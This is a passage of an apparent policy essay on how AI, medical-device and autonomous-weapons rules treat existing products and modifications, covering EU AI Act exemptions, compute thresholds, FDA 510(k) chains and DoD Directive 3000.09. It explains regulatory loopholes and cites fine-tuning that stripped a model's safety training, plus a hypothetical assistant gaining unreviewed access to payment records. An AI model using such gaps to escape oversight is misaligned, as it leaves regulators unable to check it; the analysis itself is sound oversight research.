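If Early presents its tool as suitable for city councils, the tool has to comply by August 2, 2030. If Early wrote its sales materials and instructions only for private employers, it can argue that it never intended public authorities to use the tool. The supermarket's tool could then still be exempt in 2031, four years after the sale, while every employer that bought the identical tool from Late has one that went through assessment. By August 2, 2031, the Commission has to assess how the Act has been enforced, and it can propose amendments then.

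Early can do this only because it holds its own copy of the weights. If it rented a model over the internet, the vendor would probably retire that model within a few years, and Early would have to argue that replacing it was not a significant change. The exemption is therefore most useful for products that can run unchanged for years, such as credit-scoring formulas, and less useful for assistants built on another company's latest model, which usually have to change sooner.

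### How the delay enlarges the exempt group

Postponing the rules has a temporary effect and a lasting one. The temporary effect is that nobody has to meet the requirements for Annex III systems between August 2026 and December 2027. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* objects that this lets companies sell potentially harmful systems for longer without safeguards such as risk management and human oversight.

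The delay has a lasting effect because the exemption is tied to the date the rules start. Any system that reaches the market during the delay is also exempt, and can stay exempt after the rules begin.

If the number of high-risk systems on the market is multiplied by g each year and no system ever leaves, a delay of d years multiplies the exempt group by g^d. The delay for Annex III is 16 months, or 1.33 years, so the exempt group would become about 2.5 times as large if the market doubles every year, and about 1.7 times as large if it grows by half each year. The real increase will be smaller because companies withdraw and redesign products, though a rush to beat the deadline would raise it.

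For Annex I products, the cut-off for the exemption moved by two years, because the old text set it at August 2, 2026 for all high-risk systems. The rules themselves moved by only twelve months, from August 2027 to August 2028, which is the gain Verfassungsblog (2026) reports. In the same simple calculation, the two-year shift would make this exempt group four times as large if the market doubled every year.

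For example, an AI medical device that first goes on sale in January 2027 would have missed the exemption under the old text, and its maker would have had to comply when the rules began that August. Under the new text, the maker may never have to comply unless it redesigns the device.

Lawmakers postponed both the high-risk rules and the cut-off for the exemption. The original Act already contained another way of handling a delay. Lawmakers could have postponed only the rules and left the cut-off in August 2026, and companies that launched products in the meantime would have known that they would have to comply later.

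### The objections, and the Commission's reasons

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, called the exemption "a loophole" and "a weak spot" in an interview for *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026). He argued that companies now had a reason to launch early, especially with riskier systems, which carry the most obligations. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, told Soares that a hiring system, for example, "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" if it is on the market before December 2, 2027 and nobody substantially alters it. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, expected some companies to race to market.

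Lagodinsky is right that companies have an incentive to race to sell before the deadline, though so far the race is only a prediction. Recital 39 makes this easy, because a single lawful sale before the deadline exempts all later copies as long as the design stays largely the same. A company with a fast-improving product may well decide that freezing the design would cost more than an assessment. Companies whose products are expensive to assess and rarely need to change seem more likely to race.

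Two EU data protection bodies objected to the exemption long before anyone proposed a delay: the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. In 2021, when the Act was only a proposal, their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021* opposed exempting systems already on the market, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. In 2023 the EDPS recommended deleting the exemption and applying the Act to existing high-risk systems from its first day. It thought the wording unclear and warned that some high-risk systems would never come under the Act, as the blog Recent developments in European Consumer Law (2023) reported.

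The EDPB and EDPS returned to the subject in Joint Opinion 1/2026, adopted on January 20, 2026. They accepted that the Commission had grounds for a delay (Abreu Advogados, *Opinion on the proposed “Digital Omnibus on AI” Regulation*, 2026) but worried about its effect on fundamental rights while the technology was changing so quickly. In their press release (EDPB and EDPS, 2026), they asked lawmakers to keep the delay as short as possible and to consider leaving some duties, such as transparency, on the original timetable.

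The authorities also warned that the Commission's movable deadline could undermine legal certainty. Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* adds that the authorities did not want the core requirements to depend too heavily on when standards arrived.

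In the explanatory memorandum to its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the European Commission argued that starting the high-risk rules on time would raise costs and slow innovation. It said that the rules still lacked guidance and harmonised standards, the detailed technical specifications that companies can follow to show compliance. Member states were also late in appointing the authorities and assessment bodies that would run the system. The Commission estimated that the whole package would save between €297 million and €433 million. It did not prepare its usual impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical and saw no real policy options to compare.

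The amendment clarified the exemption to provide legal certainty. Previously, a provider could not be sure whether a copy sold after the cut-off had the same status as earlier copies, and recital 39 now resolves this. The EDPS had also cited legal certainty, but as a reason to delete the exemption, which would have been clear too.

The missing standards are a good reason for the delay, because a company can't sensibly prove that it meets requirements nobody has spelled out, or have its product certified by a body that doesn't exist. They are a much weaker reason to permanently exempt systems sold during the delay, because once the standards are ready, old systems can be tested against them just as well as new ones.

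A company that designed its product in early 2027 could fairly ask for time to adapt it. But lawmakers evidently think an old high-risk system can meet the requirements by August 2030, since they demand it when the customer is a public authority. Setting the same date for systems sold to banks or supermarkets would have answered most of Lagodinsky's objection without starting the rules earlier. The Commission was also wrong to treat the package as purely technical, because moving the cut-off changes which products the Act will cover years from now, and there were other options to compare.

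Lawmakers responded to some of the criticism by replacing the movable deadline with fixed dates and shortening the extra time for marking AI-generated content. The fixed dates give companies certainty, but they are the latest the Commission had suggested, so the public faces the longest delay proposed.

### Three proposals in the US Congress

The United States has no comparable federal law, so lawmakers can still decide how to treat existing models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals on frontier AI (the most capable models) that members of Congress had put forward by December 4, 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None of these features by itself settles what would happen to a model already on sale when the law took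 effect.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a pure novelty trigger, because it would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. To cover models released before it took effect, the Act would need either a separate duty to seek approval for existing models or a power to block models already in use. Without either, it would have the same gap as Article 111, and the gap would apply to the most powerful models.

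Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The version they introduced instead bases a developer's duties on the developer's size. A summary on Capitol Releases lists risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and "ongoing assessments". Duties like these can reach old models more easily than pre-release approval can, because they apply to a company that continues to exist after each launch. An auditor in 2028 can ask about a model from 2026 if the law defines the audit broadly enough.

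Public Knowledge, a consumer group that supported the July bill, wanted this kind of coverage. In *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the group's Nicholas Garcia argues for binding rules on frontier models during development, before deployment and "after they are in widespread use". Trahan has since revised the bill. Transformer reports that the new version sets no binding federal safety standards, so an audit under it might cover an old model but have no federal standard to judge it against.

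The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Both measures could work without a novelty trigger. Evaluators already on site don't need a launch to examine a model, and liability for harm normally depends on what happened, regardless of the product's age. But a court might hesitate to apply the new liability to a model released before the law took effect unless Congress had made clear that it should.

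Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months. If the final law exempted models already on the market, the waiting period would work like the European delay, and developers could release many models before it ended. The exemption would matter most for downloadable weights, which people can keep using and adapting long after the developer has moved on to newer models.

State laws could cover some of what a federal law exempted. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have set a national standard to prevent differing state rules, but none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

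All three texts can still change. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the July bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. If the sponsors want a clause on existing models, they could follow Article 111(3), which gives developers two years to comply for general-purpose models that were already on the market. The exemption then ends even if the model has not changed.

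## How large a change must be to reopen review

Updates that are each too small to reopen a review can add up to a large change. Suppose the benefits assistant left an important medical finding out of 2% of its summaries when the agency approved it. The agency treats any rise of less than half a percentage point as minor, and each of the vendor's next twenty monthly updates adds 0.3 points. None of the updates triggers a review, but after the twentieth the assistant leaves an important finding out of 8% of its summaries.

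The agency had a reasonable threshold but applied it to each update separately. If it had compared every update with the version it originally approved, the second update would have triggered a review, because the total rise had reached 0.6 points. Coal plant owners and the EPA fought over how to measure a "modification". AI laws have the same problem, and they differ in whether they count small changes cumulatively.

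### High-risk systems in the EU

Under the EU AI Act, a change to a high-risk system reopens review if it is a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the provider's initial assessment did not plan for and that affects either compliance or the intended purpose. The Act sets no numerical threshold for such changes.

The amount of code changed doesn't determine whether a modification is substantial. If a vendor deletes the one line that makes its hiring tool keep logs, that is probably a substantial modification, because the Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs. But replacing the tool's entire underlying model would not be one if the vendor's initial assessment had planned for it, or if the new model affected neither the tool's compliance nor its purpose.

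Article 43(4) of the amended Act, in Osborne Clarke's copy, requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the provider has no plans to sell the modified system and the existing customer keeps using it. A customer that makes such a modification itself takes on the provider's duties.

Article 43(4) also makes an exception for systems that keep learning after sale. Their changes don't trigger a new assessment if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. A provider might write that it will retrain its hiring tool every quarter and release the new version only if the error rates for men and women stay within two percentage points of each other. This commitment is useful because the provider chose the test before it knew the results. A plan to "update the model regularly to improve performance" would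 be much less useful. The exception sets no limit on how large a planned change can be.

Providers will often judge their own plans, because they can carry out the assessment themselves for most of the uses in Annex III, including hiring. The Commission can later require outside assessors.

Systems that were on the market before the rules began lose their exemption if they undergo "significant changes in their designs". Under Recital 177 of the original Act, this is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, but the test for substantial modification is a poor fit for exempt systems. An exempt system never had an initial assessment, so its provider has no list of planned changes to rely on. Read literally, the test is therefore stricter for an exempt system than for one that complies. In practice, though, an authority might struggle to show that a change affected an old system's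 compliance when nobody had established that it complied.

The article mentions only changes in design, but the recital also covers changes of intended purpose. If Early, the invented company with the exempt hiring tool, began selling the same tool for deciding whom to dismiss, a court might have to rule on whether the exemption still applied.

### General-purpose models and the one-third test

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines measure changes to general-purpose models by computing power. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. Even then, its duties are limited to the modification. The Commission set the threshold high so that most fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples) would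 not bring a provider's duties.

A threshold of one third of the original training compute is very high. Training compute is usually estimated as C ≈ 6PD, where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. By this formula, training a hypothetical model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Fine-tuning all the weights on another 10 billion tokens, roughly the text of 100,000 books, takes 4.2 × 10^21 operations, or about 0.07% of the original. A company would need 500 times as much fine-tuning text to reach the threshold.

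This test doesn't apply to the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains that anything the provider does after the large pre-training run, the long first stage of training, is part of the same model's lifecycle, both before and after release. A developer could therefore quadruple a model's total compute through later training and still have the same model, while an outside company that used 40% of the original compute to modify it would become the provider of a new one.

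This is a smaller loophole than it sounds because a provider's duties continue after release. Providers must keep their technical documentation up to date, and developers of the most powerful models must keep assessing those models' risks. For a company that already complies, calling each update a new model might mostly add paperwork.

The treatment matters more for models released before August 2025, whose providers have until August 2027 to comply. The guidelines imply that one of these models still counts as the same model, and keeps the 2027 deadline, no matter how much more capable its provider has made it since.

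### Substantially modified models in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must also publish one when they deploy "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", a phrase quoted in Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). The report is due at or before deployment, according to the National Law Review.

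The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, large developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million, must publish a safety framework that includes how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to report. In effect, each large developer sets its own threshold. Outsiders can read and criticise it, which is better than a secret threshold, but two companies could make identical updates and only one would have to report.

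New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach, including the trigger for substantially modified models. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. The act will take effect on January 1, 2027, which is also the deadline for large developers to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

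California had more precise wording available. An earlier state law, summarised in the opening digest of the California Legislature's *SB 53*, requires developers to document the training data behind generative AI systems, and substantial modifications to them, released on or after January 1, 2022. The law defines a substantial modification as an update that materially changes a system's functionality or performance, and it expressly includes the results of fine-tuning. Deciding whether a change is material still takes judgment, but that judgment is based on what the system does.

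Lawmakers had also proposed a numerical test in SB 1047, a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed before signing SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The bill would have covered a fine-tuned version of one of the largest models if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

### Six modifications at 20% each

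Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^24 operations and lets anyone download it. Six companies modify it in turn, each starting from the previous company's version and using 10^24 operations, or 20% of the original compute.

| Modification | Its own share of the original compute | All modifications so far | Total compute in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 6 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 20% | 40% | 7 × 10^24 |
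| 3 | 20% | 60% | 8 × 10^24 |
| 4 | 20% | 80% | 9 × 10^24 |
| 5 | 20% | 100% | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 6 | 20% | 120% | 1.1 × 10^25 |

None of the six companies becomes a provider, because no single modification uses as much as a third of the original training compute. The modifications together pass one third at the second company and equal the original training compute by the fifth.

If each modification uses a fraction f of the original compute, their combined compute first exceeds one third of the original at modification number ⌊1/(3f)⌋ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding down. This is the seventh modification at 5% each and the 34th at 1% each.

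The Commission's FAQ applies the test to "the modification or fine-tuning", which suggests that each company counts only its own work. Which model counts as the "original" for the sixth company is also debatable. If it is the version the company downloaded, which had already taken 10^25 operations to train, the sixth modification adds only 10%. Companies would then find it easier to stay under the threshold as the chain grew longer.

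The AI Act does add up compute for another purpose. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The provider then has two weeks to notify the Commission. In the example, the sixth modification takes the model over that threshold. But it is unclear who would send the notice, because the one-third test alone wouldn't make the sixth company a provider, and the original developer may not know the modified version exists.

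According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations covers the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful answers) or other material modification. The model in the example would need 96 modifications to reach the threshold. However, the threshold only determines whether a model counts as a frontier model. Once a model is above it, the law has no numerical test for further changes, and the developer again relies on its own definition of "substantially modified".

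The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems don't make clear whether updates should be judged separately or together. Judging them together seems the better reading, since otherwise a provider could avoid review by splitting a redesign into small updates. The baseline is the initial assessment, so an authority could compare today's system with the one assessed then and treat the whole difference as the change. However, the definition of a substantial modification refers to "a change" in the singular, so a provider could argue that each update stands alone. Article 111 refers to "significant changes" since the cut-off, and the plural slightly supports adding them up under that article too. The high-risk rules haven't taken effect yet, so the courts have had no occasion to decide.

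### Compute as a measure of novelty

Compute thresholds rest on the assumption that a model needs a lot of computing power to be dangerous. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published figures that make California's threshold of 10^26 operations look too high. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes a further remark that many used "considerably less" and cites a clarification on Twitter that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

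Even counting reinforcement learning, as SB 53 does, these models were trained with no more than 10^26 operations, so they are not frontier models under the law. Anthropic could change one of them radically without having to publish a transparency report under SB 53, provided its total training compute stayed at or below that threshold.

Anthropic may still be covered by the law. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same post, points out that "most" leaves room for Mythos and Fable to have used more, and training one such model is enough to make a company a frontier developer. Anthropic also publishes system cards whether or not SB 53 requires a report. But a less forthcoming company with equally efficient methods could release a model of similar ability and publish nothing.

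The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's and probably still covers many of these models. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would be far below California's threshold but at three times the EU's. The Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities, regardless of its compute, and Article 51(3) requires it to amend the thresholds when necessary to keep up with better algorithms.

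Any fixed threshold will need this kind of updating. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two thirds each year. A capability that took 3 × 10^26 operations in 2025 would take 10^26 in 2026 and about 3.3 × 10^25 in 2027. By then, a company could sell a model with that capability while staying well below California's threshold.

California lawmakers anticipated the problem in *California SB 53* (2025), which includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and can recommend changes. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards, which the state released in November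 2026.

Compute is an even worse measure of modifications. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on just ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. That is far below the threshold in the one-third test. A company could also spend heavily on compute to teach a model Icelandic grammar and barely affect its risks. Compute still attracts regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and nobody has to agree on what counts as dangerous. It is a reasonable way to decide which new models deserve attention first, but a poor way to decide whether an approved model has become a different one.

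Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies set limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss has an advantage over compute because it also falls when training methods improve. But as Kaplan explains, it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. If a developer improved a model only through reinforcement learning, its pretraining loss would not change.

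### Medical devices that qualify by resemblance

For half a century, American law has let medical devices change in small steps from an approved baseline. In 1976 Congress gave the FDA broad powers to review devices before sale and grandfathered those already on the market. It also let companies sell a new device if the FDA found it "substantially equivalent" to an existing one. The FDA may have cleared that existing device in the same way, so a chain of clearances can lead back to a device the agency never tested for safety.

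This route is known as 510(k), after a section of the law. The new device must have the same intended use as the older one, called the "predicate", and either the same technology or a different technology that is as safe and effective and doesn't raise different questions of safety. Companies usually don't have to run a clinical trial. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court noted that a 510(k) review took the FDA an average of 20 hours, compared with about 1,200 hours for a full approval.

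One chain ended in DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal artificial hip. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the hip's ancestry through 95 devices and more than five decades. The FDA cleared the ASR XL without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after British data showed that about 13% of patients needed another operation within five years.

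A chain of comparisons can go wrong even if each one is fair. If each new device can be 2% worse than its predicate without anyone objecting, after ten steps the latest device could be about 18% worse than the first, since 0.98^10 is about 0.82.

In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues (2023) examined 510(k) devices that had the most serious class of recall between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 devices whose predicates they could identify, 56 (44%) had a predicate with a recall of the same class. The recalled devices were 6.4 times as likely as matched devices to have such a predicate. This is good evidence that reviewers should consider a device's ancestry, though it doesn't prove that the predicates' faults carried over, because some kinds of device are riskier than others and matching can't remove every difference.

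The FDA has a better rule for a company's changes to its own device. The company needs a new clearance if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under FDA guidance from 2017, it should compare the changed device with the version the agency last cleared, so small changes add up, as they should have for the benefits assistant. But each new clearance resets the baseline, and the newly cleared version can then serve as a predicate for another company's device.

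AI devices need more frequent changes than hip implants do. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to authorise changes in advance, through a "predetermined change control plan". In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. The agency published its final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024.

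For example, suppose a company sells software that finds possible tumours in lung scans. Its plan allows it to retrain the software on images from new scanners, as long as the software still finds at least 90% of the tumours in a test set that the developers never use for training. The company can immediately release a retrained version that finds 93%, but not one that finds 88%. If it wants the software to look for heart disease as well, it needs to make a new submission, because the plan doesn't cover that change.

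This resembles the AI Act's exception for planned changes, but the FDA has to authorise the plan, while many European providers will assess their own. Congress also guarded against one kind of chain by requiring a competitor that uses the lung software as a predicate to compare its product with the version the FDA cleared, without any changes later made under the plan.

A plan like this works for a product that does one thing. It is harder to write for a general-purpose assistant, because a stronger model may have abilities that the plan's author never thought to list. The benefits agency could have planned to accept any new model that summarised claims at least as accurately as the last. The 2026 model would have passed easily, and nobody would have checked whether it had also become good at getting into payment records. A useful plan for such a system would have to test for abilities the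 assistant is not supposed to have.

### When a high threshold is the safer choice

Not every change should reopen review. If a vendor releases one update a month and each review takes 90 days, about three updates are always waiting. If one of them fixes a security flaw that lets outsiders read claimants' bank details, requiring a review would leave those details exposed for another three months.

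Under the FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes, a company generally doesn't need a new clearance for a change that only strengthens cybersecurity and affects nothing else, or for one that only returns the device to its cleared specification. The company documents the change and releases it. Anthropic would have found it much harder to adjust Fable 5's safeguards quickly under a rule that treated every change to a filter as a new product.

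A low threshold can also discourage companies from making fixes, as with Early's biased hiring tool. And an office that has to examine every change to a prompt's wording will soon approve changes without reading them, and may miss an important one.

These are good arguments against reviewing every small change separately, but not against adding the changes up. A regulator could let vendors release minor updates and urgent fixes immediately, then require a full review once the total difference from the last fully reviewed version passed a set limit. If an urgent fix came bundled with a stronger model, the vendor could release both first and submit the whole package for review within, say, 30 days. The vendor would then have some reason to ship the fix on its own.

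The total would have to be based on what the system does, since compute and lines of code are poor guides. The benefits agency could keep the claim files it used for testing in 2024, run every update on them and compare the results with the 2024 scores. Once automated, this might take an afternoon. The comparison would have caught the rising share of incomplete summaries at the second update. It would not have found new abilities that the 2024 tests didn't cover, and the scores would mean little if the vendor had trained a later model on the test files.

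## Weapons reviews: new weapons, modified weapons and software that is not called a weapon

A change threshold helps only if the rule covers the product. The benefits agency could compare every update with the 2024 version and still never give its assistant a full review, because it classified the assistant as drafting software. Armed forces have the same problem with much deadlier products. They review some weapons more closely than others, and software can miss the closest review if nobody counts it as a weapon.

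### What makes a weapon new

The main international rule is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Because the article covers methods, a new way of using old equipment can need a review too. But the article doesn't define "new", and it doesn't require states to repeat a review or publish the result.

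The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) filled some of these gaps in its 2006 *Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods of Warfare*. Under the guide, a weapon can be new to a state without being new technology, so an army that buys a forty-year-old missile for the first time should review it. The guide also calls for a review when a modification alters an existing weapon's function, or when a state modifies a weapon that has already passed review. A state that joins a new treaty may need to review even its unmodified weapons again. The guide is only advice, though, and it sets no minimum size for the modifications that call for a review.

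It also predates most of the concern about weapons that learn in service. Its advice on modifications is hard to apply to them in practice. If the software keeps adjusting itself in the field, the weapon may soon differ from the one the lawyers reviewed, but because nobody decided to modify it, there is no obvious moment to call the lawyers back. An army could avoid this by freezing the software before the review and treating each retrained version as a modification. In 2021 the ICRC recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, which would probably rule out a weapon that rewrote its own targeting rules in combat.

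The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policies. For autonomous weapons, the most important policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires a legal review when the armed forces acquire or modify such a weapon, and for some of these weapons it also requires a much more demanding review by senior officials.

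### Two approvals before fielding

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The operator can select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of a certain model.

The United States does not ban autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out. The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment by deciding where, when and why to use the weapon, without approving each shot.

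Suppose a company proposes a drone that searches a desert for mobile radar units and destroys them without human approval. Three officials must approve the project before formal development starts: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check whether the drone is designed to stay within the time and area its commander intended, and to stop or request human input if it can't. They also look at the risk to bystanders, the testing plans and a preliminary legal review.

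The second review comes before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the research official. The officials now need evidence as well as plans, including a completed legal review and results from realistic tests, some of them against enemy interference. They must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the drone if it misbehaves, and that somebody is monitoring changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use".

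The directive requires senior approval before development and again before fielding. This approval has no expiry date, and a weapon that entered service before 2012 had passed both points before the directive existed. The directive does list autonomous weapons that have never had a senior review among those that need one, but it sets no time for reviewing an old weapon unless somebody modifies it. In practice, this works as an unwritten grandfather clause.

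### Weapons that skip the senior review

Four groups of weapons are exempt from the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, if they have no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously.
- Weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. An operator must supervise them, and they may fire only at objects.
- Supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against objects.
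- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some kinds of jamming.

These weapons still need testing and a legal review. The directive does not apply at all to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines, or autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Software in that last group is therefore exempt from the directive's testing and legal requirements as well as the senior review.

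The defensive exemptions make sense because a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is easier to abuse because it depends on what the developer intends. Software that could choose its own targets still qualifies if nobody intends to use it that way. The EU's "intended purpose" has a similar weakness.

Under the directive, commanders still need approval to use or modify an exempt weapon outside its exemption. Defence acquisition rules must also require a written record of the decision that a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. A working group can advise on borderline weapons, but only when a military department or agency asks it to. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the new version of the directive left key terms ambiguous and still allowed waivers of the senior review.

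### Five differences that send a weapon back

Once an autonomous weapon has passed the senior review, a modified version needs another if it differs substantially in any of five respects. The radar-hunting drone could change in all five.

| What differs | An example for the drone |
|---|---|
| System algorithms | A new neural network recognises the radar units |
| Intended missions | The drone escorts convoys instead of searching for radars |
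| Intended operating environment | It flies over a city instead of a desert |
| Intended targets | It attacks supply trucks as well |
| Expected enemy countermeasures | The enemy now uses heated decoys |

The difference also has to take the weapon outside what the officials approved. An approval for "radar units in uninhabited desert" would therefore stop applying sooner than one for "air defences in any terrain". As with planned changes under the EU AI Act, an office can avoid later reviews by describing its product broadly at the start. The directive does at least require a comparison between the modified weapon and the version that passed, so a long series of small changes should eventually count.

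In the last row of the table, unusually, the enemy makes the change. The paragraph applies to modified versions, so it probably doesn't reopen the approval of an unmodified drone that meets unexpected decoys. A separate duty partly covers that case, because the service that owns a weapon must monitor for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing.

Further testing is the directive's main protection against changes to weapons already in service. After initial operational tests, engineers must check that any later change has not degraded critical safety features, whether or not the weapon ever had a senior review. The Congressional Research Service gives machine learning as an example of such a change. Engineers can find a broken safety feature this way, but they are less likely to ask whether a weapon that works perfectly should search for and attack trucks in a city,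 which is a question for senior officials.

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and doesn't require officials to do the missed review later. The waiver covers only the senior review, so the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality remain.

### How often the Pentagon has used the review

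In March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet needed the senior review. In August 2023, a senior official said of the review process, "We have started that," but would not go into detail because the matter was classified. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes both statements. In September 2023, the Pentagon declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, and DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes it as still largely unforthcoming in June 2026.

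So there is no public count of reviews, approvals or refusals. The zero up to 2019 does not mean the armed forces had no autonomous weapons. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary who signed the 2023 directive, said the department had used autonomy in weapons for decades. She gave as examples the Aegis and Phalanx defence systems, which fit the defensive exemptions. Perhaps nobody was developing anything outside the exemptions, or perhaps some offices were unsure when the rule applied.

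The second explanation has some support. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 rewrite made an unclear process usable by adding a flowchart and the working group, without imposing major new limits on development. The directive grew from 15 pages to 24.

### A base-defence gun with new software

In a hypothetical case, an army base has a gun that shoots down incoming rockets. It fires without the operator's approval, though the operator can stop it. It has never had a senior review, because it defends a base and fires only at objects. When small drones begin to get through, the army installs a neural network that can tell a drone from a bird.

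New algorithms are first on the list of differences that can reopen a senior approval, but this gun has no such approval. It would need one only if it no longer fit the exemption, and it still fits, however different the software is. Engineers have to test the change and lawyers have to review it, but no one has to tell the under secretaries or the vice chairman.

The engineers could easily be reassured by a lower error rate even if the new software made more mistakes in total. Suppose the old software examined 100 harmless objects a day and mistook one in 10,000 for a threat, which is one mistake every 100 days. The new software mistakes only one in 50,000, but it detects much smaller objects and so examines 5,000 a day. It therefore makes a mistake every ten days, ten times as often as the old software, although its error rate per object is a fifth as high. The Duke Energy case depended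 on the same difference between a rate and a total.

If the army then trained the network to fire at the people launching the drones, the gun would lose its exemption, which covers only firing at objects. It would need both senior approvals, even though the gun and the base were the same.

### A crewed vehicle made autonomous in steps

On a plain reading, converting a crewed armoured vehicle into an autonomous one requires a senior review, however old the vehicle is. The directive covers autonomous weapons that are "modifications of an existing non-autonomous weapon system".

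The conversion may happen in stages, though. Suppose an army office first installs software that drives the vehicle, while a gunner several kilometres away still picks every target. The next version finds possible targets and ranks them for the gunner. Both versions are semi-autonomous and exempt. In the third, the software fires at the top-ranked target unless the gunner objects within five seconds. The vehicle can now select and engage targets without further input, and the exemptions for defensive weapons don't apply because it is an attacking weapon.

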